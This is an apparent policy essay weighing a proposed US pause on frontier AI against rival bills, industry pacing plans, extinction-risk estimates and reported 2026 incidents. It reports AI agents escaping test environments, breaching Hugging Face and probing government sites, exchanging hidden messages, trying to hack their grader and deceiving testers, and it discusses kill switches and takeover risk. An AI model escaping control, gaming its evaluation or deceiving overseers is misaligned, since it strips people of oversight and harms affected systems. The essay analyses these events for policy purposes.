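Under the plank that El-Sayed calls an "AI Kill Switch," developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Cloud and data center operators would have to cut off a system's access when lawfully ordered to. El-Sayed notes that a bipartisan bill already supports part of this. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models that it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would also have to build the technical means to do so.

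El-Sayed wants regular drills to prove that the switch works. This is one of his most practical ideas, and emergency planners already run drills for fires and power failures. A drill might show that engineers can't find every running copy of a model, or that a hospital's records system stops working when the model does. If officials have never tried a shutdown and fear what it would break, they may hesitate to order one when it is needed. But drills can't help with copies outside the system. If thieves steal a model, or a company publishes it for anyone to download, an order to the developer will not shut down those copies, and an order to American cloud operators will reach only the ones running on their machines.

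Under the October plan, the cabinet-level AI safety agency would enforce all this. It could send inspectors into laboratories, block releases, and order a pause or a shutdown, powers that few regulators have. El-Sayed sounded more modest in December, when he spoke of an agency "to monitor new and emerging threats" in the statement that Stanton reported.

Much of the October plank is about holding the agency accountable. If tests revealed a danger, the agency would have to act automatically, so that officials could not quietly let a powerful company off. It would have to publish any exemption, and its officials could never profit from the companies they regulate. A scientific board chosen by someone outside the agency would oversee how the agency is governed, whereas the board in the bill only advises.

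El-Sayed calls the agency both "cabinet-level" and "independent," but an agency can't easily be both. The president can fire a cabinet secretary, and El-Sayed says Trump can't be trusted to keep people safe from AI. Members of traditional independent commissions serve fixed terms to protect them from presidential pressure, but they don't sit in the cabinet. The outside board may be his way of giving a cabinet-level agency some independence. But if the president could fire the agency's head for blocking a release, the board would need real authority to make much difference.

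Fees from the industry would pay for the agency, much as drug companies' fees already cover a large part of the FDA's work on new medicines. But many of those drug fees come with applications for new products, and during a pause AI companies would have no new frontier models to submit. The agency would need money most then, while it was hiring staff and writing its first rules. A fee based on revenue or computing power would solve this, or Congress could pay the initial costs.

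El-Sayed's rule on breaches is the strictest of several proposals. A developer would have to alert the government within 24 hours whenever an AI system escaped its test environment, gained unauthorized access, or deceived its testers. A separate bill that Moran has promoted would give companies seven days after discovering an incident to notify the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would allow 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under that bill, a company would have to report a loss of control even if it caused no harm.

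Existing rules have not ensured that AI companies report every incident. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 breach involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told European regulators about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI partly blames uncertainty about what the European law requires companies to report. Mackenzie Arnold, who runs LawAI's work on US law, concluded that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient," according to LawAI's account of a panel on the breaches.

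A short deadline is useful when the same system may be attacking other companies, but it doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the problem. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had found a way onto the internet and were sending each other secret messages. El-Sayed does not say whether the 24 hours would start with the breach or with its discovery. Starting with the breach would give companies a strong incentive to monitor their systems more closely, but they would break the law whenever they failed to notice a breach within a day.

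The deception rule could create a lot of paperwork. El-Sayed's June platform called for outside testers to try to get models to deceive people, and each time they succeeded, the October rule would apparently require a report within a day. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deception. El-Sayed's rule would probably need a similar exception, or the agency would have to search for real emergencies among thousands of routine test results.

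The plan also calls for protecting whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* (2026). The federal statute that protects people who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public covers only government employees, Tech Policy Press explains. Workers at private companies generally have protection only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the worst risks from AI are not yet illegal. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI engineer from being fired for warning officials about the Hugging Face breach in advance. A pause would make such warnings more important, since a company's employees would be the most likely to know about a secret training run.

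The table compares the main provisions of the bill, as its sponsors and Roll Call describe them, with El-Sayed's plan.

| Subject | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | What El-Sayed keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|
| End of the pause | An agency is running and has set rules and a review process | Keeps the need for rules and adds certification by independent scientists |
| Data centers | No halt in the sponsors' summary | Adds a wait for new AI data centers, an idea from S. 4214 |
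| Superintelligence | Permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds people, or could disempower humanity | Keeps the ban, but applies it to AI that outthinks people or could escape control |
| Self-improvement | Ban on AI that can modify its own functions | Adds a ban on letting AI take over frontier research |
| Shutdown | Removal of any ability to subvert shutdown commands | Adds a working off switch, drills and duties for cloud operators |
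| Agency | Cabinet department with an advisory board | Keeps the cabinet rank and adds industry fees, automatic action and a stronger board |
| Breaches | No reporting deadline in the sponsors' summary | Adds reports within 24 hours |

The planks on the pause and the bans set no penalties of their own. Since El-Sayed builds on the bill, he presumably accepts its prison terms and its provision for dissolving companies.

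### The case for stopping first

Supporters of a halt rely heavily on AI companies' own statements. Sanders argues that if the people in charge admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more powerful. His office cites 2025 promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop developing systems they could not operate safely, and a 2023 promise by Anthropic to pause or delay new models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. The office says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor these promises, and it presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to them.

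The companies could answer that they have not reached the point at which they promised to stop, but each decides for itself when it has, while competitors keep working and investors wait for the next model. Casar told reporters that leaving companies to set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments in September, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Supporters of the bill have reason to doubt that these commitments will last longer than the earlier ones if nothing makes them binding.

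Binding rules would also address El-Sayed's point that no company can stop the race alone. If Anthropic stopped training new models tomorrow, its customers and many of its researchers could move to OpenAI or Google within months, and the danger would hardly change. A law would stop all the American companies on the same day, so none would fall behind the others. This is a strong argument for legislation over voluntary restraint, and some executives have come close to making it. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill on data centers cite Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis as saying he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms.

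But Hassabis and Amodei both made their support depend on other countries. An American law can solve the problem of competition between Anthropic and OpenAI, but not with laboratories in China. Sanders and Casar would start at home while negotiating with other countries, whereas Hassabis and Amodei seem to want assurance about foreign rivals first. Their remarks therefore support El-Sayed's proposed treaty more clearly than a pause that begins before the treaty exists.

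Supporters also argue that no other dangerous product is as free from regulation as AI. Casar says the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and El-Sayed would put the same burden on AI companies. But his pause goes further than the comparison supports, because regulators do not usually freeze an entire industry while they write rules. In 1962, Congress began to require proof that drugs worked, but companies kept selling older drugs during the years the FDA spent reviewing them.

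The supporters' best reply is that regulators can withdraw a bad drug after it harms the people who take it, but a superintelligence could harm everyone and might be impossible to withdraw. In an Associated Press interview, Sanders asked whether people really want to build something that "could act independently of human control" once it is smarter than they are. Some people who build AI share these fears. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, endorsed the bill and said the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity." Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and backed the bill because "we shouldn't be playing such games."

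Those two statements support the bill for different reasons. Scholz thinks disaster is likely, while Cerón Uribe's argument requires only that disaster is possible and the stakes are too high to gamble on. His argument would appeal to more people, since it holds even if the danger is much smaller than the 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade that El-Sayed cites as a high estimate. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. A pause that removed a modest part of that risk could be worth a great deal of lost profit.

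The same arithmetic could justify stopping almost any technology if someone imagined a terrible enough outcome, so the probability has to rest on evidence. Supporters point to the breaches of 2026. Sanders's office quotes an OpenAI agent's unsettling message to the others, "We should obey collective," but the message alone doesn't show that the agents had a lasting goal or would have resisted shutdown. OpenAI took two weeks to notice the agents, which is better evidence for a pause because it shows that a leading company could not keep track of its own systems. Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, also says that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

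A pause would also do harm that nobody could undo, such as the deaths of patients whom a better model might have helped to cure. Supporters try to limit this harm by leaving existing AI in use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, likewise propose an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe AI. People would still miss out on the benefits of the models that would have come next.

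Congress could end the pause if it turned out to be a mistake, and the companies would still have their researchers, chips and data, but there might be no way to correct the mistake of building a superintelligence. This is a powerful argument for waiting until people know how to control such a system, which is what the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for. It does not by itself support the permanent ban that El-Sayed wants. For that, he would need to show either that nobody could ever be confident of controlling a superintelligence, or that people should refuse to build one even if they could. He has not yet made either argument in detail. However, a later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban.

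## The case for regulating without a halt, and the case for building on

Many people who share El-Sayed's worry about AI would rather regulate the companies than order them to stop. Mallory McMorrow, who ran against him for the Democratic nomination until July, published one of the more detailed plans of this kind around May 2026. She describes the problem much as he does. In *The Senate Is Sleepwalking into AI Disaster*, she wrote that the laboratories "grade their own homework," that a company that slows down for safety loses ground to its competitors, and that AI was already training AI.

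### Test the models and keep an off switch

McMorrow would make frontier models pass an independent safety review before the public could use them. To give the government the expertise for this, she proposed a national AI laboratory modeled on the ones that built and oversee the country's nuclear technology. Companies would have to report dangerous behavior by their models, much as airlines report near misses. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones. People would have a right to know when AI played a part in a decision about their job, loan or medical care, and could appeal to a human.

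She also wanted to protect American AI from rivals. She called the most powerful models a "strategic asset" and proposed tighter export controls on chips and a requirement that laboratories raise their security to government standards. Her essay proposes only one binding international ban, on AI in the nuclear chain of command, which is far narrower than El-Sayed's proposed treaty.

McMorrow wrote that "a serious safety framework is good for the people building AI well" because the lack of rules rewards the worst companies. She did not discuss a pause, which El-Sayed had not yet called for. In June her spokesperson, Jackson Boaz, told Bridge Michigan that seatbelts and crash tests were meant to build trust in cars, not to slow innovation. He worried that adversaries would catch up while Americans concentrated on "slogans or purity tests." Boaz was talking about AI regulation at a time when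 El-Sayed wanted public ownership, but his concern about adversaries would apply at least as well to a pause.

The comparison with cars has the same weakness as the one with drugs. McMorrow cited more than 30,000 deaths a year before seatbelts. Regulators could learn from those deaths, but people might not get a second try with a superintelligence.

A Senate bill would do part of what McMorrow wanted. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many.

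Developers of these models would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy, which would have 90 days to set it up. On request, developers would hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Testers would attack each model with the skill of sophisticated criminals or spies, partly in classified settings, and give the developer a report on the risks they found. Nobody could release a covered model without taking part, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

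The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of the bill's enactment. The program would also develop options for the government, potentially including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill is milder than its fines make it look. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly in the tests, because the penalty is for refusing to take part. The restriction applies to release, so a company could also use a dangerous model internally. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which the largest AI companies could afford, though the bill sets no maximum.

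Hawley and Blumenthal mainly want information. They say they want Congress to regulate "on the basis of empirical testing," which is the best reason to prefer their bill, S. 2938, to a halt. A pause commits the country to an expensive remedy before anyone has systematically measured the danger, and it leaves scientists with no new frontier models to study. Under the bill, testers could examine each new model in detail, and Congress could still order a halt if the results were frightening enough.

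The bill has no direct way to act on bad results, but the AI Kill Switch Act would provide one. El-Sayed cites that act, a Lieu–Moran bill, in support of his own kill switch. A shutdown order could apply to one model while the rest of the industry carried on. Together, the two bills would let the government look for dangerous models and stop them. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked in September for a testing law that included "the power to block" unsafe models, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

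El-Sayed agrees with much of this, but he came to doubt that such rules would arrive in time. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had complained about the slowness of politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If Congress is that slow, a law that lets development continue may always be a few models out of date.

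A review at release also can't prevent a model from escaping during earlier testing. One of McMorrow's examples was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release in April. Testers put it in a secure system and told it to escape. It did, and emailed a researcher to say so. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face also got out during a test. McMorrow's incident reports would have informed the government only after these escapes.

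Regulators could fix this by reviewing models before development as well, as Sanders and Casar would after their pause. The two sides would then want similar agencies with similar powers, and would disagree mainly about whether companies may keep training models while the government hires staff and writes rules. That disagreement would matter little if the agency took three months to set up, but if it took three years, companies could build several generations of models.

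### Rogers, Trump and Huang on winning the race

People who want to keep building worry more that another country will get ahead. In March 2026, six months before El-Sayed called for a pause, Mike Rogers said the choice was to "lead the charge or fall behind." He said that AI was already bringing powerful advances in medicine, manufacturing and farming, and that a consistent national framework would offer "an opportunity to take it all to the next level," Bridge Michigan reported.

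The Trump policy framework that Rogers supports calls on Congress to keep data centers from raising electricity costs and to streamline federal permits for AI infrastructure. So Rogers favors federal action, but mostly the kind that would help companies build. None of the remarks Bridge Michigan quotes are about losing control of AI.

Trump had to respond to warnings about AI in September, after Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for caution. On September 29 he met technology leaders at the White House, where six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding (webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally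 binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump also signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. In official documents, the phrase can now describe a chatbot that drafts letters, so a law banning superintelligence would need an especially clear definition of the word.

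A few days later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), whose headline also mentioned progress at his summit with President Xi Jinping. Trump does not seem to have rejected all cooperation, because Amodei later praised the White House for steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump also has not dismissed every idea that El-Sayed supports. In June he told reporters that it would be "very interesting" for the American people to benefit from the success of AI through a partnership between the government and AI companies.

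Companies can at least reach a voluntary accord quickly. They signed this one 17 days after Amodei published his plan for slowing down, and Congress rarely passes anything that fast. But the government can't use the accord to punish a company that skips an audit, so El-Sayed's objection to leaving safety to the companies applies directly to it.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, argued before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the United States should stay ahead in AI. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, wrote that "America must win the global AI competition" for its security and prosperity. He thought that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should have first access to the most advanced chips and more of them than any other country. He also defended open models, which anyone can download, partly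 because researchers can examine them and make them safer. He did not mention a pause in his written statement.

The hearing was about export controls. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang acknowledged smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that his company had complied with the rules. He also has a commercial interest in the wider argument, because a halt on new data centers would reduce Nvidia's sales.

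Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, said more bluntly that "sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, was just as determined to keep American AI from China's military, but she also said that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. Fear of China can therefore coexist with support for strict limits at home.

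How much ground the United States would lose in a pause depends partly on the size of its lead. Chris McGuire, a former US official, estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer, and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. A witness cited his estimate to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in testimony published by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors a tough line on China. The witness used the figures to argue against selling advanced chips to China, and rejected the idea that sales would leave the country "addicted" to American technology. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, also stressed export controls in June, in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026).

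The better these export controls work, the longer the United States could pause without losing its lead. Evidence that China is getting around them therefore strengthens the case against a pause. At Huang's hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. An official who wants to keep building and also tells Congress that export controls can hold China back needs to reconcile the two positions, because effective controls make it less urgent to keep building.

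### What a halt would cost

Amodei, who wants AI companies to slow down, makes one of the most developed arguments against a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe developers couldn't make AI safe.

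Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. If so, people who are ill now have a lot to lose from even a short delay. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

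Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year worldwide. Suppose AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and a one-year pause would delay every cure by a year. The pause would then lead to about five million more cancer deaths. To save that many of the world's eight billion people in expectation, it would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about one-sixteenth of a percentage point. Anyone who takes seriously the 10 percent risk that El-Sayed cites as a high estimate might think a pause could easily do that.

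It is less easy if a pause in America would let another country build the same systems a year later, because the risk might then hardly fall. But the estimate of five million is probably too high. Doctors could keep using existing AI during a pause, and trials of new drugs take years however quickly a model finds them. The economic loss is harder to calculate, but it could also be large. If frontier AI added one percentage point to annual growth in an economy of about $30 trillion, a year's delay would cost roughly $300 billion a year in output until the country caught up.

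A halt could also weaken America's defenses. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for resisting AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If a foreign power kept improving its models while American companies paused, American hospitals and banks could have to defend themselves with weaker models. The danger would grow with the length of the pause, so it is a much stronger objection to an open-ended halt than to one of a few months.

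El-Sayed's answer is that competition with China does not justify the risk, and that the two countries should agree to stop. His answer is strongest if nobody can control a superintelligence. In that case, getting there first would be no victory, since the winner would lose control along with everyone else. If control turns out to be manageable, though, letting an authoritarian government get there first could be a disaster. People who think control is likely to fail therefore tend to see the race as pointless, and people who think it will probably succeed see a strong reason to win. (Whether China would actually stop is a separate question.)

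Amodei says the danger depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so it isn't fixed like the odds in a dice game. This is a fair objection to treating a single estimate of doom as final. But the least careful developer's choices may matter most, and the rest of the industry can't control those without rules.

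He answers that companies also compete on safety. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This may well improve conduct among companies that recruit from the same small group of researchers, but it would probably do little to change a company that cares more about catching up than about its reputation.

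### The slowdown the companies proposed

Amodei published the first of his two essays on September 12. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader judging their performance. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

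He proposed three steps. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that this means giving evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step whether or not other companies followed.

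In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They might need the government's help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

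Amodei ranked possible agreements with countries such as China by difficulty. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He thought the hardest would be "full pacing, or even 'pause,'" in which governments agreed to substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. The international pause that El-Sayed wants falls into this last category.

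OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would admit evaluators too. He welcomed the idea of federal standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right." (Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers.)

But none of the three offered to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," and Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be." El-Sayed's pause would legally bar companies from training the next frontier model until independent scientists had certified safety. The September plan would let companies keep training while they spent more time on safety, and each company would decide how much time was enough until they reached an agreement. Under the Sanders–Casar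 bill, an executive who broke a legal pause might go to prison, while an executive who gave up on pacing would mostly risk embarrassment.

Amodei thinks a slowdown makes sense now, though it did not in 2023. He said that studying 2023's models to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two of such research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

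Supporters of a halt could accept nearly all of this, because researchers could still study today's models during a pause. Continuing slowly would have the advantage of letting researchers also study new models, which might reveal problems that current ones don't have. But they might discover such a problem by building the first model they can't control.

Other people in the industry distrusted the plan. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic." Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a handful of laboratories in one country, protected by an antitrust waiver, set the limits for everyone. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules,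 according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

Gomez and El-Sayed want very different things, but both object to letting a few executives write the rules. An antitrust waiver would let the companies coordinate without necessarily giving the public any say. A law with public hearings and an independent regulator would address that objection even without a pause. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, considered the necessary cooperation between companies and countries "highly unrealistic." She suggested governments could encourage a slowdown by making AI companies responsible for the risks they create, or by limiting data centers' access to electricity and water. The second idea is close to El-Sayed's proposed wait on new data centers.

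Amodei published more specific proposals on November 30, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. As an experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

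Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was unimpressed by the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided that he had been too generous and changed the 50 to 85. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI might need six more generations to become dangerously capable once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

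The longer waits that Amodei wants the law to require would add much more time, between one year and about 18 months over the same six generations. That is close to the extra year or two that he says could greatly reduce the risk. These figures are maximums, because a company could keep using its older models for research during each wait.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless,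 he would resume development, but only as fast as America needed to avoid losing.

Lifland's version answers part of the argument about falling behind, because it would not commit America to pausing indefinitely while China advanced. El-Sayed's plan has no such limit, so American companies would have to keep waiting even if China refused to stop.

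## How great and how near the danger is

Whether an open-ended wait is justified depends on how large the danger is and how soon it might arrive. In the October plan that Avachat posted, El-Sayed cited forecasters and whistleblowers who see odds "as high as 10%" of human extinction from AI in ten years. He also cited three sets of incidents from 2026 in which AI agents hacked or misused other people's computers.

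### Where the 10 percent comes from

El-Sayed did not name these people. The most likely source is Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human goals and values. On September 9, Hubinger replied to Coxon's resignation post on social media, writing that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*.

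The figure is one researcher's judgment, and Hubinger showed no calculation behind it. If anything, El-Sayed understated the estimate, because he presented 10 percent as a maximum and Hubinger had given it as a minimum. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) wrongly attributes the estimate to the company, calling it "Anthropic's admission," although Hubinger had written "I personally think."

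Hubinger also considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about later systems that could improve themselves. He wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to find one. These points support El-Sayed's demand to stop training new models better than they support his alarm about the current ones.

Geoffrey Hinton gives a similar-sounding estimate for a much longer period, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades, according to Common Dreams. A risk of 10 percent per decade would add up to about 27 percent over thirty years, above Hinton's range. The two men could still agree if most of the danger falls in the first ten years, for instance because people either learn to control superintelligence by then or fail to.

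Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models from human feedback, expects trouble sooner. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

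Christiano's warning is hard to compare with the others, because "high" could mean 20 percent or 70 percent and a takeover might leave most people alive. But it is more relevant to El-Sayed's plan than the extinction estimates are, because the plan would ban any AI that could escape human control, whether or not it would kill anyone. If Christiano is right, a law that takes effect in 2029 would be too late.

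### What larger groups have estimated

Larger samples generally give lower numbers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked how likely it was that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The median answer was 5 percent, or 10 percent when they asked specifically about a failure to control AI. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

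Hubinger's worry is therefore common among AI researchers, but his estimate is well above the typical one. The survey's main question set no ten-year deadline and counted permanent disempowerment along with extinction, both of which should have pushed the answers up. Most invited researchers did not take part, and nobody knows whether they worry more or less than those who did.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, got much lower estimates from skilled forecasters. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on near-term questions, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular risks. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert put it at 3 percent. The participants argued for months, but neither group changed the other's estimates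 much.

The superforecasters' track records are a reason to trust them over Hubinger, who has none, but those records come mostly from elections, wars and economic data. They underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. That error doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction, since people could keep control of AI even if it improves faster than expected. But it weakens any argument that the danger is small because capable AI is far off.

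Both the survey and the tournament also predate the 2026 incidents and the models involved in them, so the respondents might give different answers now. The two studies are still better evidence of what informed people think than a few quotations from September, because journalists look for the most worried insiders. El-Sayed's version makes one man's view sound like a finding. A fair summary for a Senate speech would be that many AI researchers put the risk of a catastrophe at 5 or 10 percent, some put it much higher, and skilled forecasters have put it below 1 percent.

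### What the agents did, and what harm followed

El-Sayed's case is stronger when he cites the incidents, because companies and governments have confirmed the basic facts of each one. His descriptions of them are less reliable.

The most serious incident is the July breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking skills. Altman said in late September that it was "still the most severe event we've seen" (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). OpenAI later disclosed that four other online services had been affected (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). The agents communicated through unauthorized message boards, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says they exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

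In August, OpenAI published an account of the failures that led to the Hugging Face breach, as Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot," according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged hacks by their own systems, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

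It is less clear how much damage the agents did. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, writes that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems and that the agents had been probing it since May 13. Both claims need confirmation from the companies before anyone relies on them. If they are true, the breach was expensive and OpenAI missed signs of trouble for two months, but the harm was still to computers and the people who had to repair them.

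El-Sayed's second example is "rogue AI agents meddling with" the websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two SEC websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The information was public, and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, reached private accounts or changed anything. It said most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, in which agents looked up public web pages to answer questions.

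The Education Department incident was worse in what the agents tried to do. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found rogue activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at government sites in five states, though it could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

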